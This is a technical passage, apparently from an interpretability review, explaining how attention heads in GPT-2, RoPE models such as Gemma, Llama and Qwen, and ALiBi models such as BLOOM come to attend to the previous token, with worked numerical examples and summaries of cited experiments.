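The closest match to the derivation comes from a small transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes a test that gave this model position vectors without token embeddings. One first-layer head had its highest logit at offset 1 and about equal next-highest logits at offsets 0 and 2, matching the symmetry of a cosine centred on offset 1. Adding random tokens made the peak less sharp, and offsets 0 and 2 each received about 7 percent of the attention. Another first-layer head peaked at offset 2. With position vectors alone, it gave 59 percent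 of its attention to the token two places back and 28 percent to the previous one.

GPT-2 small uses a less direct method. In 69 of its 144 heads, offset 1 (the previous token) receives more attention on average than any other offset, but few of these heads concentrate sharply on it. The sharpest is L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from 0), where the second-strongest offset receives about 1 percent as much attention as offset 1. The figure is 18 percent for the next sharpest head, L5H6, and 33 percent for L2H2 and L3H3. Only six of the 48 heads in the first four layers stand out as previous-token heads.

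These heads do not depend on exact position vectors. L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 keep nearly the same attention patterns after averaging the position table in groups of ten. This averaging gives ten neighbouring tokens the same vector, so a head that compared one entry with the next would not work. With similar averaging, the model can still repeat "apple orange" or "orange apple" on request, giving the correct first word a probability above 99 percent. Its performance begins to break down only when the groups reach about 50 or 100 positions.

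The model must therefore get the finer detail elsewhere, probably from the causal mask. When a first-layer head spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, its output changes as the number of tokens grows. Later heads can use this change to infer position. Feeding the model one word repeated 1,024 times exposes the effect, because the tokens then differ only in position. By layer 2, their vectors form a helix that differs from the one in the original table but lies in nearly the same three dimensions.

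L2H2's query points along the new helix toward later positions, a use of the helix that the cosine derivation does not suggest. The logit therefore rises steadily from one token to the next. The mask removes all later tokens, which would leave the current token with the highest logit. But L2H2 also gives a low logit to any token that matches the current one, so the previous token has the highest logit instead.

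Suppose the rising part gives scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four tokens of "Dog bites man again", and "again" loses 3 points for matching itself. The scores are then 1, 2, 3 and 1, and "man" gets 61 percent of the attention. If the previous token were also "again", it would lose 3 points too. The real heads have the same weakness when a word occurs twice in a row.

L4H11 works differently, with logits that peak distinctly at offset 1 without needing a reduction at the current token. Averaging the new position signal in groups of ten just before L2H2 ruins that head's pattern, but doing the same just before L4H11 does little harm. L4H11 seems instead to combine information that earlier, less precise heads have already written into each token's vector.

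A second experiment supports this account. It prevents every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 but leaves the position table intact. L4H11's attention then no longer follows its usual pattern. However, the experiment blocks both the evenly spread attention that may supply the position signal and the early previous-token heads that read it. It therefore shows that L4H11 depends on earlier attention, but not which part matters more.

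Changing L4H11's attention can also change what the model copies. When a prompt asks GPT-2 small to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", the model gives "turtle" 99 percent probability after "ninja". Redirecting L4H11 so that "pirate" appears to follow "ninja", and doubling the head's output, raises "pirate" to 65 percent and reduces "turtle" to 26 percent. Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changes, probably because other heads pass on the same information, as one would expect given the six early heads.

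Kamoda and colleagues found a similar rising score in the first layer by analysing only the model's weights. GPT-2 adds a trained constant vector, the query bias, to every query. The bias adds two terms to the four in the earlier expansion, one pairing it with the token and one pairing it with the position. In many heads, the bias-position term rises almost linearly through the text. With the causal mask, it favours nearby tokens much as ALiBi does. The position-position term oscillates and also favours nearby tokens.

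Removing each term in turn showed that the two mixed content-position terms had relatively little effect on attention. In one head, L0H7, the sum of the two purely positional terms predicted the preference for nearby tokens well. The same sum did not predict attention well in L0H1, which attends strongly to earlier copies of the current token. In that head, the content term ranges from about −50 to 100 and the position-position term from roughly −40 to 0, so a match between identical tokens can easily outweigh distance.

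### Splitting a key into content and position

For heads that respond to both content and position, one way to separate the two influences is to write the key at position $j$ as $k_j = P_j + E_j$, where $P_j$ is a fixed vector for that head and position, and $E_j$ contains what remains. The exponential of the logit then becomes a product:

$$e^{q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d} = e^{q_i^\top P_j/\sqrt d}\; e^{q_i^\top E_j/\sqrt d}.$$

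A softmax over the position logits gives the head's positional kernel, which is the attention each token would get if all the content parts were equal. The actual attention is the kernel multiplied by the content factors and rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the kernel at "again" gives "man" 85 percent and each of the other three tokens 5 percent. With the content logits from the first example, 2 for "dog", 1 for "bites" and 0 for the rest, "man" gets 60 percent and "dog" gets 26 percent. The head's attention therefore depends on both position and content, even though its kernel depends only on position.

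In later layers, averaging a head's keys at each position $j$ over about 500 texts estimates $P_j$. The average still contains some content, but if similar words occur at every position, that content adds the same vector to each average. This adds the same constant to all of a query's attention scores, which does not change the softmax.

Kernels in GPT-2 small commonly concentrate on the last few tokens, decline slowly with distance, or stay nearly flat. In the first layer, three heads have the first kind, seven the second and two the third. Each kernel's shape changes little from one query to another.

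The split shows that heads with similar content preferences can have different kernels. L0H1, L0H5 and L0H10 all attend to earlier copies of the current token. L0H5 has a nearly flat kernel and can find a copy almost anywhere in the text, while the other two attend more to nearby copies. The induction heads L5H0, L5H1 and L5H5 also have nearly flat kernels, as expected, since induction relies on matching content.

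The method works best when the position part is fixed. Even in the first layer, the split is only approximate because layer normalisation rescales each token's vector before attention. Later in the model, a vector can encode how many sentences came before, which depends on the text as well as the position. Averaging over 500 texts hides this variation.

### What else a head can read from the position vectors

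Under absolute encodings, a head can copy a token's position along with its content, and later layers can use either. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax* (2023) removed GPT-2's table of position vectors to keep position out of the input vectors, and let relative distance affect only the attention scores.

In GPT-2 small, content and position share the same 768 coordinates, but training can still keep them largely separate. Yedidia found that the token embeddings have little of their length in the three dimensions where position varies most. The leading directions of position also use relatively few coordinates strongly, perhaps 40. As a result, words and positions interfere less than they would if they pointed in random directions.

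A head can also attend to a fixed position, however far away it is. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the attention sink at GPT-2's first token. Across 300 examples of 40 tokens each, tokens in the second half of the text gave the first position an average of 56 percent of their attention in eight of the model's twelve layers. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's reduced this to 2 percent, while erasing the first token's embedding left the average at 56 percent. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the position and hardly at all on which token is there.

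The query bias explains much of this preference. In most of the deeper layers, the bias aligns with the first position's key, which raises that position's logit for every reading token. Setting the bias to zero cut average attention to the first position from 56 to 25 percent. Ran-Milo and colleagues stress that GPT-2's mechanism is not general, since models without a query bias, and even models without positional encoding, also develop sinks.

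They also tested which form of the position vector the later layers read. After the first layer's feed-forward network, they swapped the raw vectors of the first two positions, and attention to the first position stayed at 56 percent. When they also swapped the feed-forward network's response to those vectors, attention fell to 4 percent. As with the helix in layer 2, later heads use a processed version of the position vector, so it is hard to predict what they do from the original table alone.

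GPT-2's attention also depends on absolute position, which complicates the idea that the model learns relative position from absolute vectors. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) compared attention on the same sentences before and after shifting their position numbers, for example to start at 10 instead of 0. GPT-2's attention patterns changed drastically in every layer, which would not happen if the heads depended only on the offsets between tokens. The shift also removes the first position's special vector, which could account for part of the change.

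### Positions counted in words and names

GPT-2 may also build signals for positions that are not in any position table. For example, to complete "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a key to" with "Anna", the model could carry the answer forward as "the first name in the sentence". This label stays correct if extra words move both names to later positions.

In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda calls these signals emergent positional embeddings. The idea came from earlier research on sentences of this kind. In that work, some heads pass on whether the correct name came first or second. Researchers could transplant this information between sentences whose names were at different absolute positions, which is good evidence that the heads use the order of the names, at least in this task.

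For a more general test, Nanda gave GPT-2 small prompts with a fixed opening followed by seven random words, each one to three tokens long. A probe used the vector at the last token of each word, taken after layer 3, to predict which of the seven words it was. It could often distinguish words at different places in the sequence even when they ended at the same absolute token position, but it did much worse on the later words.

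The probe results are weaker evidence than the transplants. Absolute position still correlated with word number across the dataset, and the probe may have used other clues, such as whether a word's last token began with a space. Nanda also recorded no overall accuracy figure and tried only one layer and one opening. Most importantly, the experiment didn't test whether any head reads the word number. A direct test would be to remove the directions the probe found and check whether heads that attend to the previous word stop doing so.

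## How do heads find the previous token with rotary encoding?

A GPT-2 head can find the previous token because its input vectors contain some record of position. RoPE instead rotates every query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, without adding a record of position to the input vectors. The head's trained matrices therefore have to produce queries and keys that, once rotated, match best when the key is one position before the query.

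### Identical keys and a query turned back

Barbero and colleagues prove that a single RoPE head can attend to the previous token with any precision short of 100 percent, in texts up to a fixed length. In their construction, every token has the same key $k$, whatever word it is. Every token also has the same query, which is that key turned back by one step:

$$q = R_{-1}k.$$

If a head has a single pair of coordinates that turns by 1 radian per token, RoPE turns the keys of the four tokens in "Dog bites man again" by 1, 2, 3 and 4 radians. It also turns the query of "again" by 4 radians, but the query started 1 radian behind the keys, so it ends at 3 radians and points the same way as the key of "man". Any other word in third place would match equally well.

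With more pairs, and leaving out the factor $\sqrt d$, the logit is

$$a_{ij} = q^\top R_{-r}k = \sum_t \lVert k^{(t)}\rVert^2\cos\bigl((r-1)\theta_t\bigr).$$

RoPE produces the same sum of cosines as sinusoidal position vectors, so a head that uses only the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions has the same false peaks at offsets 7 and 45.

A false peak is always slightly lower than the true one, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Longer queries and keys widen this gap, which is how Barbero and colleagues reach any desired precision in their proof. With one pair, though, the necessary lengths soon become impractical. To give the previous token nine times as much attention as the token at offset 7, the head has to multiply its cosines by 55. For the token at offset 45, the factor is about 14,000.

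Using several frequencies solves the problem much more efficiently, because their cosines return to their peaks at different offsets. Each head in Gemma 7B has 128 pairs of dimensions. The table shows the sum of cosines as a fraction of its peak, for a head that gives equal weight to the pairs it uses.

| Pairs in use | Offset 1 | Offset 0 or 2 | Offset 7 | Offset 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fastest | 1 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.9998 |
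| The fastest 32 | 1 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| All 128 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The fastest 32 pairs remove both false peaks but broaden the true peak. Adding the slow pairs broadens it further, because they hardly rotate over a few positions and so raise the logits of all nearby tokens by almost the same amount.

The construction needs different words to have the same key, even though a key is a matrix times the token's vector. Wendler (2025) points out in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)* that the head needs some component with the same value in every token's vector. A bias could supply it, or earlier layers could learn to create it. The key matrix reads only that component and maps it to a fixed vector. The query matrix does the same, but also rotates the result back by one position and multiplies it by a strength. Wendler built such a head by hand, with 64 coordinates,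 and ran it on 20 tokens at strengths of 1, 10 and 100. In Wendler's experience, real previous-token heads usually look like the version with strength 100.

### Does RoPE make attention fade with distance?

The construction shows how a head can avoid the decay with distance that Su and colleagues expected from RoPE. If the head rotates its query back by $s$ steps instead of one, the sum of cosines peaks at offset $s$, even if $s$ is 1,000.

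Rotating a normally distributed vector leaves its distribution unchanged, so for random, independent queries and keys, the logit has the same distribution at every distance, with a mean of zero. This result, from Barbero and colleagues, refutes the idea that RoPE always weakens attention to distant tokens. But trained queries and keys are neither random nor independent, so the result doesn't show how often trained heads favour nearby tokens.

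Attention does fade with distance when the query and key point the same way before rotation. The match is then perfect at offset 0 and falls to 0.97 after one token, 0.74 after six and 0.53 after 44. This is the pattern in the bottom row of the table, with the peak moved from offset 1 to offset 0. Su and colleagues had this kind of case in mind, and Barbero and colleagues reproduced the decline with vectors whose entries were all ones. They saw no clear decline when they repeated one random query and one random key at every position, so the vectors have to be aligned with each other, not just constant across positions.

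If a query and key are misaligned at offset 0, moving them apart in the sequence can improve their match. A previous-token head relies on this to give the previous token, at offset 1, a higher logit than the current token.

Alignment before rotation is natural in a head that matches like with like, for example one that connects "dog" to an earlier "dog". Wendler shows that if the query and key matrices read the same directions, the logit between two identical tokens is

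$$\sum_t \lVert x^{(t)}\rVert^2\cos(r\theta_t),$$

where $x^{(t)}$ is the part of the token's vector that the head reads into pair $t$. Nearer copies therefore tend to score higher. The head can reduce this preference by using only the slowest pair, which at 1/10,000 radian per token keeps 99.5 percent of the match after 1,000 tokens, but it cannot remove it entirely. *LLM Biases* (2026) agrees that RoPE can make attention depend on position without necessarily favouring either recent or early tokens.

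### Previous-token heads in trained models

Barbero and colleagues compared their construction with a real head using the logit's upper limit, which is the product of the query's and key's lengths divided by $\sqrt d$. The logit reaches this limit only if the two vectors point the same way after rotation. In a previous-token head in Gemma 7B's first layer, the previous token's logit was between 18 and 45 percent of the limit on a short example. In two heads where each token attends to itself, the logits reached roughly 70 to 90 percent of the limit.

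Barbero and colleagues expected the previous-token head to fall further short, because it has to learn a different rotation for each pair, whereas a self-attending head only needs equal queries and keys. They call the learned solution strikingly similar to theirs. That seems generous for a match of 18 percent, although two random directions in 256 dimensions would typically reach only about 6 percent. The head works well without perfect alignment. Even the smallest gap between the previous token's logit and the current token's was 10.6, which gives the previous token about 40,000 times as much attention.

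Some heads attend to the previous token only if it is a particular token. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found a head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. Its logits are about 7 for an apostrophe in that position, 2 for the marker and zero or less for other tokens. This head cannot give every token the same key, because it has to distinguish an apostrophe from other tokens.

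Cheng and colleagues list the slash-dominant heads at each offset. At offset 1, they list 39 of the 448 heads in Gemma 7B, 50 of the 1,024 in Llama 3 8B and 86 of the 784 in Qwen2.5 7B. The Llama and Qwen models are versions trained to follow instructions. Far fewer heads are listed at offsets 3 and 4. Gemma's only head at offset 4 is also listed at offsets 1, 2 and 3, so it attends broadly to nearby tokens rather than sharply to one offset.

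The next table shows the previous-token head with the highest slash score in each model, with layers and heads counted from 0.

| | Gemma 7B, L0H7 | Llama 3 8B, L0H2 | Qwen2.5 7B, L21H15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ordinary text | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Score on random tokens | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Queries: share in one direction | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Keys: share in one direction | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
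| Incoming vectors: share in one direction | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Score with some fast pairs unrotated | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The three middle rows measure how similar the vectors are before RoPE rotates them. Each gives the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along a single direction. A share of 1 means that all the vectors lie on one line (rank one). In each model, the share for queries, keys or both averages above 0.9 across all the slash-dominant heads and is lower in other heads. The vectors' lengths also vary little, with a standard deviation of at most 12 percent of the mean.

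When queries and keys hardly change from token to token, neither do the lengths and angles in RoPE's logit formula. They become constants of the head, and only the offset is left to vary:

$$a_{ij} \approx \sum_t A_t\cos(r\theta_t + \varphi_t).$$

Barbero and colleagues' construction is the special case where $\varphi_t = -\theta_t$ and $A_t = \lVert k^{(t)}\rVert^2$. A trained head can use other values, as long as the cosines add up to a peak at the right offset.

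A head whose keys are all identical meets the positional definition of Urrutia and colleagues, although the offset that gets the most attention might still vary with the reading token. If only the queries are identical, all reading tokens score keys by the same rule, but that rule can still depend on the words being attended to. Qwen's head is closer to having identical queries, since its keys are less alike. It scores higher on random tokens, which suggests that some words in ordinary text draw some attention away from the previous token. Eight of the nine previous-token heads for which Cheng and colleagues give detailed figures scored higher on random tokens.

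The bottom row of the table comes from an intervention in which Cheng and colleagues left about a tenth of the pairs unrotated, all from the fastest third. An unrotated pair still contributes to the logit, but its contribution no longer depends on the offset. The scores of these three heads fell by at least 80 percent, whereas the same change to medium or slow pairs lowered them by less than 7 percent. The test was less informative for two other previous-token heads in Gemma, L19H13 and L13H3, because their scores fell by the same amount whichever third the pairs came from.

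A more specific test follows from splitting the contribution of one pair into two parts:

$$\cos(r\theta+\varphi) = \cos\varphi\,\cos(r\theta) - \sin\varphi\,\sin(r\theta).$$

The first part is the same for a token one place back as it would be for one a place ahead, so only the second part can make the head prefer one direction. In the example with one pair at 1 radian per token, $\varphi$ is −1. Without the second part, the match is 0.54 at offset 0 and 0.29 at offset 1, so "again" attends more to itself than to "man".

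Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, removed this second part from a previously identified previous-token head in each of three RoPE models: Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3 8B. Induction, which relies on previous-token heads, disappeared in all three. This is the strongest evidence that trained heads use RoPE as the construction describes, because Li removed only the part of the logit that distinguishes backward from forward offsets.

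### Why the queries and keys hardly vary

Wendler suggested finding positional heads by searching for query and key matrices of rank one. Measurements by Cheng and colleagues show that this search would miss many of them. In Gemma's L0H7, two directions account for 95 percent of the keys' squared length, but the key matrix needs 135 directions to reach the same share of its squared size, and the incoming vectors need 180. Neither the matrix nor the set of vectors is close to rank one, so the keys are alike because of how the matrix acts on those vectors.

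Suppose, for example, that the vectors are (3, 1, 0) for "dog", (3, 0, 1) for "bites" and (3, −1, 0) for "man". They all make the same angle with the first axis, so they lie on a cone around it. The first coordinate corresponds to Wendler's constant component. A key matrix that weights this coordinate heavily and the other two lightly produces almost the same key for each word. Other heads can still use the other two coordinates to tell the words apart.

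Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation on every token in the vocabulary in the first layer, where the incoming vectors are the token embeddings. In Gemma 7B, the embeddings had very similar components along the direction that dominated each slash-dominant head's queries or keys. In Llama 3 8B, the components varied more but were still concentrated. The models rescale each token's vector before attention, so the angle to the shared direction matters more than the vector's original length.

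Cheng and colleagues attribute the near-constant vectors in Qwen2.5 to the large trained biases that the model adds to every query and key. If the bias is much larger than the part that depends on the word, every token ends up with nearly the same vector. The cone does not explain these vectors, because in Qwen2.5's first-layer heads the strongest single direction of the query or key matrix accounted for only 17 to 28 percent of an embedding's effect on average, compared with 74 to 99 percent in the other two models. GPT-2's previous-token mechanism also uses a query bias, but there the bias works only with a position signal already in the token's vector.

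Neither explanation is as well supported in deeper layers, where the incoming vectors also depend on the surrounding text. For example, 21 earlier layers have already changed the vectors that reach Qwen's L21H15.

A compression experiment suggests that the remaining directions matter little overall, though they have some use in programming tasks. Cheng and colleagues replaced query and key matrices that used few directions with simpler versions, which removed 6.5 percent of Qwen2.5's query and key parameters. The model's average score on LongBench, a set of 21 tests with long inputs, stayed at 37.8, but its score on programming tasks fell from 63.7 to 57.1. They did not restrict the experiment to slash-dominant heads.

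### Faint peaks hundreds of tokens back

A sum of cosines can have smaller peaks far from the main one. Cheng and colleagues found possible examples between offsets 500 and 5,000, using the lower threshold of 0.001 for this range. In Llama 3 8B, four heads passed this threshold, all in the first two layers. Qwen2.5 7B had many more, and Gemma 7B had none.

Qwen's head L0H7 scores above 0.1 at offsets 1 and 2 and has faint peaks near offsets 912, 924 and 937. The faint peaks are about 12.6 tokens apart, the distance over which the fastest-rotating pair makes two full turns. This spacing fits the idea that the distant peaks are by-products of the frequencies that create the near peak, though Cheng and colleagues did not test it.

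The peaks also appeared on random tokens, and the heads' queries or keys were again nearly constant. But 0.001 is a low threshold. Perfectly even attention in a 6,000-token prompt would give a score of about 0.00045 at offset 500, nearly half the threshold. Even a head that scored several times the threshold would copy very little from any one distant token. These peaks are therefore weak evidence that a model uses a head to retrieve information from a fixed distance.

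### When gradient descent finds the previous token

Finding such heads in trained models does not explain why training produces them. Cheng and colleagues address this with a theorem about a small transformer that has two attention layers and one head in each. It learns from prompts made of number problems and answers,

$$x_1,\ y_1,\ x_2,\ y_2,\ \ldots,\ x_q,$$

in which each answer $y_i$ is the dot product of $x_i$ with a hidden vector that changes from prompt to prompt. The inputs come from a small fixed set, so the last input, $x_q$, usually appears earlier in the prompt as well. The model can then solve the problem by copying the answer that followed it. For this, each answer has to collect its own input from one token back, and $x_q$ has to find the answer that carries a matching input. The task is a form of induction.

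The theorem describes training in two stages. In the first stage, gradient descent changes only the first layer's queries, which start at zero. By the end of this stage, at least $1-\epsilon_1$ of each token's attention is on the previous token, where $\epsilon_1$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the prompt length $N$ grows. In the second stage, only the second layer's queries change. That layer learns to attend to answers whose inputs match $x_q$, and the final prediction error is at most of order $N^{-1/4}$. The number of training steps is at most polynomial in $N$ and the number of possible inputs.

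The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Cheng and colleagues assume that every token's vector contains a constant part shared by all tokens, in line with the cone, and a separate part for its content. They also fix the first layer's matrices so that its queries and keys can use only the constant part. The first head therefore cannot respond to words from the start, and training only has to choose an offset. It learns offset 1 because the task places each input one position before its answer. Cheng and colleagues note that, by the same reasoning, the head would learn a different offset if the task placed inputs and answers that far apart.

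Two assumptions concern the frequencies. Coordinates that carry content have to turn so slowly that they barely rotate over the whole prompt. For the $n$ frequencies that act on the constant part, the sum of cosines has to be close to a single spike:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{n}\cos(\theta_s x) \approx \begin{cases} C_1 + C_2 & \text{if } x = 0,\\ C_2 & \text{if } x \neq 0,\end{cases}$$

with an error of order $C_1/N$ at most. Here $x$ is the distance from the peak in tokens, and $C_1$ is the height of the spike above a constant background $C_2$.

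Cheng and colleagues consider this condition confirmed because the sum over the most active frequencies in each of their three models has a clear peak. But standard RoPE frequencies cannot satisfy it in long prompts. A spike has to fall by the same amount one token from its centre as it does two tokens away. For a pair with frequency $\theta$, the two falls are $1-\cos\theta$ and

$$1-\cos 2\theta = 2(1+\cos\theta)(1-\cos\theta).$$

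Since no standard frequency exceeds 1 radian per token, $2(1+\cos\theta)$ is at least 3.08. Each pair's contribution therefore falls at least three times as far within two tokens of the peak as within one, and the same is true of any sum of pairs with positive weights. The peak is broad, as in the earlier table, where the fastest 32 pairs reached 0.89 one token from the peak.

Training could still succeed with such a peak, because the softmax can concentrate attention on the previous token once that token's logit is far enough above its neighbours'. The theorem shows that gradient descent finds the head under idealised conditions, but it does not cover the frequencies used in Gemma, Llama or Qwen, or networks that have to learn to ignore content.

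### Are these heads built into the architecture?

Cheng and colleagues call slash-dominant heads "intrinsic" to the model architecture because the heads keep their patterns on random tokens. That experiment changes the prompt but keeps the trained weights and the encoding, so it shows only that the pattern does not depend on meaningful text. It does not test what would happen with a different encoding, or whether the architecture would produce these heads whatever it was trained on. In the theorem, the arrangement of the training data determines the offset.

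Cheng and colleagues studied only RoPE models. They expect that ALiBi might also let heads work on unfamiliar prompts, and that slash patterns may depend more on context in models with NoPE or sinusoidal vectors.

Previous-token heads, such as GPT-2's L4H11, also exist under other encodings. Li compared seven models: GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which use learned absolute vectors; BLOOM-1b1, which uses ALiBi; and the three RoPE models. Li identified previous-token heads in all seven using repeated random sequences, so RoPE heads are not unique in attending to the previous token when the tokens are random.

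The encodings differ in how the heads' matrices produce the pattern. Li examined the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines how a head scores two token vectors before any rotation. The eigenvalues of a matrix describe how it stretches or turns vectors. They are real if the product is symmetric, meaning the score stays the same when the two vectors swap roles, and complex if the matrix rotates vectors. Li therefore measured the imaginary share of the eigenvalues' total size and used it to rank each head against the others in its model.

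The five strongest previous-token heads in each RoPE model had a median rank between the 79th and 89th percentiles. In the other four models, the median was between the 14th and 26th. If the encoding made no difference, the chance that every RoPE model's median would be higher than all the others would be 1 in 35, or 2.9 percent. Li's explanation is that a head with learned position vectors can match neighbouring positions by their similarity, while a RoPE head has to build in a rotation.

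Public training checkpoints of Pythia models also suggest that previous-token heads form during training. Every head began with eigenvalues like those of a random matrix. The distinctive rotational profile of previous-token heads emerged together with their attention to the previous token. These heads kept much of their rotational component, while most other heads gradually lost theirs.

Li's comparison shows that previous-token heads can develop under at least three encodings. However, not every difference in their matrices can be attributed to the encoding, because the sample includes only one ALiBi model and two families of RoPE models, and the models differ in size, training data and other design choices.

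## How do heads find the previous token with a distance penalty or no encoding?

A RoPE head can learn a rotation that puts its highest logit at offset 1. ALiBi subtracts a fixed amount from the logit for each step back, so the current token, at offset 0, always has the smallest penalty. With NoPE, first-layer logits do not depend on position. Under both ALiBi and NoPE, a head can therefore single out the previous token only through differences between the token vectors.

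### Eight ranges, fixed before training

In a layer with eight heads, ALiBi's slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256, and each is half the one before. Suppose all tokens match the query equally well, so that only the penalty affects attention. Each further step back then multiplies a token's weight by $e^{-m}$. Far into a long text, the token at offset $r$ receives the share

$$\alpha(r) = (1-e^{-m})\,e^{-mr}.$$

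The last column of the table counts the nearest tokens, including the current one, that together receive 90 percent of the attention.

| Slope | Current token | Previous token | Tokens receiving 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 39% | 24% | 5 |
| 1/4 | 22% | 17% | 10 |
| 1/8 | 12% | 10% | 19 |
| 1/16 | 6.1% | 5.7% | 37 |
| 1/32 | 3.1% | 3.0% | 74 |
| 1/64 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 148 |
| 1/128 | 0.78% | 0.77% | 295 |
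| 1/256 | 0.390% | 0.388% | 590 |

A model therefore has short-range and long-range heads before training starts. Training can strengthen or oppose these ranges through the content logits, but it cannot change the slopes. Press and colleagues tried trainable slopes, which gave weaker results on inputs longer than those in training. The best fixed sets had slopes between 0 and 1, with more of them close to 0.

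No choice of slope produces a previous-token head by itself. With equal content, the previous token's share of attention is $e^{-m}(1-e^{-m})$, which peaks at 25 percent when the slope $m$ is about 0.69. In layers with 16 heads, the steepest slope is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. This is close to the optimum, but the current token still receives 51 percent of the attention.

These figures also show a weakness in Cheng and colleagues' slash score, which they applied only to RoPE models. The three steepest heads in the table would exceed their 0.1 threshold at offset 1, even though each attends more to the current token than to the previous one.

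### How content can move the peak

To attend mainly to the previous token, an ALiBi head has to give it a content logit that exceeds the current token's by more than the slope. It can do this by giving a low logit to any token that matches the current one. GPT-2's head L2H2 does this, and combines it with a logit that rises towards later tokens. ALiBi's distance penalty already supplies that rise, so the head only has to learn to lower the current token's logit.

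The resulting attention pattern is broad. If the head gives no attention to the current token, the previous token receives 39 percent of the attention at slope 1/2 and 51 percent at slope 0.71. For the previous token to receive 90 percent, the logit would have to fall by 2.3 with each step back. A head with slope 1/2 would therefore need another 1.8 per step from the token vectors, which would have to contain some information about position.

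In the first layer, they contain none. Write $s(b,a)$ for the content logit that word $a$ receives when the head reads from word $b$. To favour the previous token, the head needs

$$s(b,a) - m > s(b,b).$$

If the same word occurs twice in a row, $a$ equals $b$ and the condition becomes $-m > 0$, which is false. At the second "again" in "again again", the first copy receives less than 38 percent of the attention at slope 1/2, and less than half at any slope. A first-layer ALiBi head can therefore favour the previous token in many texts, but not when neighbouring words are identical.

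Later layers do not always remove the problem. For example, in an artificial text that repeats one word with no start token, all tokens enter the first layer with the same vector and therefore have the same value in each head. A head's output is a weighted average of these identical values, so it is the same at every position, whatever the weights. The feed-forward network then changes every token in the same way, so they enter the next layer identical too. The keys in a head are therefore identical in every layer, and content logits do not favor any token. Far into the text, every ALiBi head in every layer has the weights in the table.

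This is a derivation, not a measurement of a trained model. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* proves the part about identical vectors for NoPE, the T5 bias, ALiBi and RoPE. T5 and RoPE heads can still single out offset 1 on this input, because T5's trained bias or RoPE's rotation can favour it even when all the keys are equal, but ALiBi's fixed penalty cannot. This failure is harmless here because copying from any token gives the same result, but it proves that the penalty never identifies the previous token without using content.

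A start token, which many models place before the text, breaks the symmetry. First-layer heads mix some of its value into every later token, and the amount shrinks with distance. In a head with slope 1/256 and equal content logits, the start token receives 0.8 percent of the attention at position 100 and 0.008 percent at position 1,000. From the second layer on, vectors at different positions therefore differ slightly, and heads can use the difference. Ordinary text has a similar effect, because the words before each token vary.

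### What is known about trained ALiBi heads

Little has been published on this question. Li identified previous-token heads in BLOOM-1b1, so trained ALiBi models can overcome the distance penalty. But no one appears to have studied how these heads do this, which slopes they have, or how induction works in BLOOM or in MPT, another family of language models with ALiBi. In 2024, Barbero and colleagues suggested analysing ALiBi as they had analysed RoPE.

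Li found that the query-key matrices of BLOOM's previous-token heads had unusually little rotation compared with the model's other heads. This is consistent with the mechanism above, because a matrix that lowers the logit between matching tokens can be symmetric and needs no rotation. But the result does not distinguish this mechanism from others, because GPT-2 small and the other models with learned position vectors showed the same lack of rotation.

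In the closest study of individual slopes, *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024) trained a very small two-layer model with slopes of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256 in each layer. They measured attention between related words in ten English stories. When a verb came after its subject or object, heads with steeper slopes attended more strongly to that subject or object. For pronouns and the earlier words they refer to, the head with slope 1/16 had the highest average attention in the second layer.

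Clark and colleagues conclude that different slopes help a model follow different kinds of relation. However, the distance penalty alone could produce much the same ranking. With equal content, a head with slope 1/4 gives more weight than one with slope 1/16 to tokens up to six places back, and less to tokens further back. Verbs tend to be close to their subjects and objects, while pronouns can be far from the words they refer to. The averages therefore do not show whether the heads detected these relations or only attended at the right distance.

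In a second test, which does not depend on interpreting attention, they trained models in which every head had the same slope, trying seven slopes from 1/256 to 16. None of these models predicted human reading times as well as the model with mixed slopes, which suggests that having a range of slopes is useful in itself.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *When Attention Goes Blind*, Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) trained 148-million-parameter models with different penalties, using three sets of random starting weights for each penalty. The table shows the models' validation loss (lower is better) and their scores on two tests of finding a password within the training length (1 is the best possible score).

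| Penalty | Validation loss | Password before filler text | Password inside a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default slopes | 2.846 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Steeper slopes | 2.994 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Default slopes, logarithm of distance | 2.883 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Default slopes, penalty capped | 2.847 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Steeper slopes shorten the heads' range, and performance fell on all three measures. Taking the logarithm of the distance lengthens the range. At slope 1/2 and an offset of 2,048, it reduces the penalty from 1,024 points to 3.8, so no head is confined to nearby tokens. But loss rose, and the models were much worse at finding a password inside a document. Short and long ranges both seem to matter, although the logarithm did no harm on the easier password test. None of these tests measured attention to the previous token.

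The paper is mainly about a numerical limit. When a logit is low enough, its exponential is too small for the computer to store, so the attention weight becomes exactly zero. Schröder and colleagues calculate that, if content scores are equal, this happens at about 124 tokens in the BLOOM-560M heads with the steepest distance penalty and at 22,358 in those with the gentlest. In measurements of BLOOM, MPT and Falcon-RW, another ALiBi model, weights became zero in roughly the predicted pattern.

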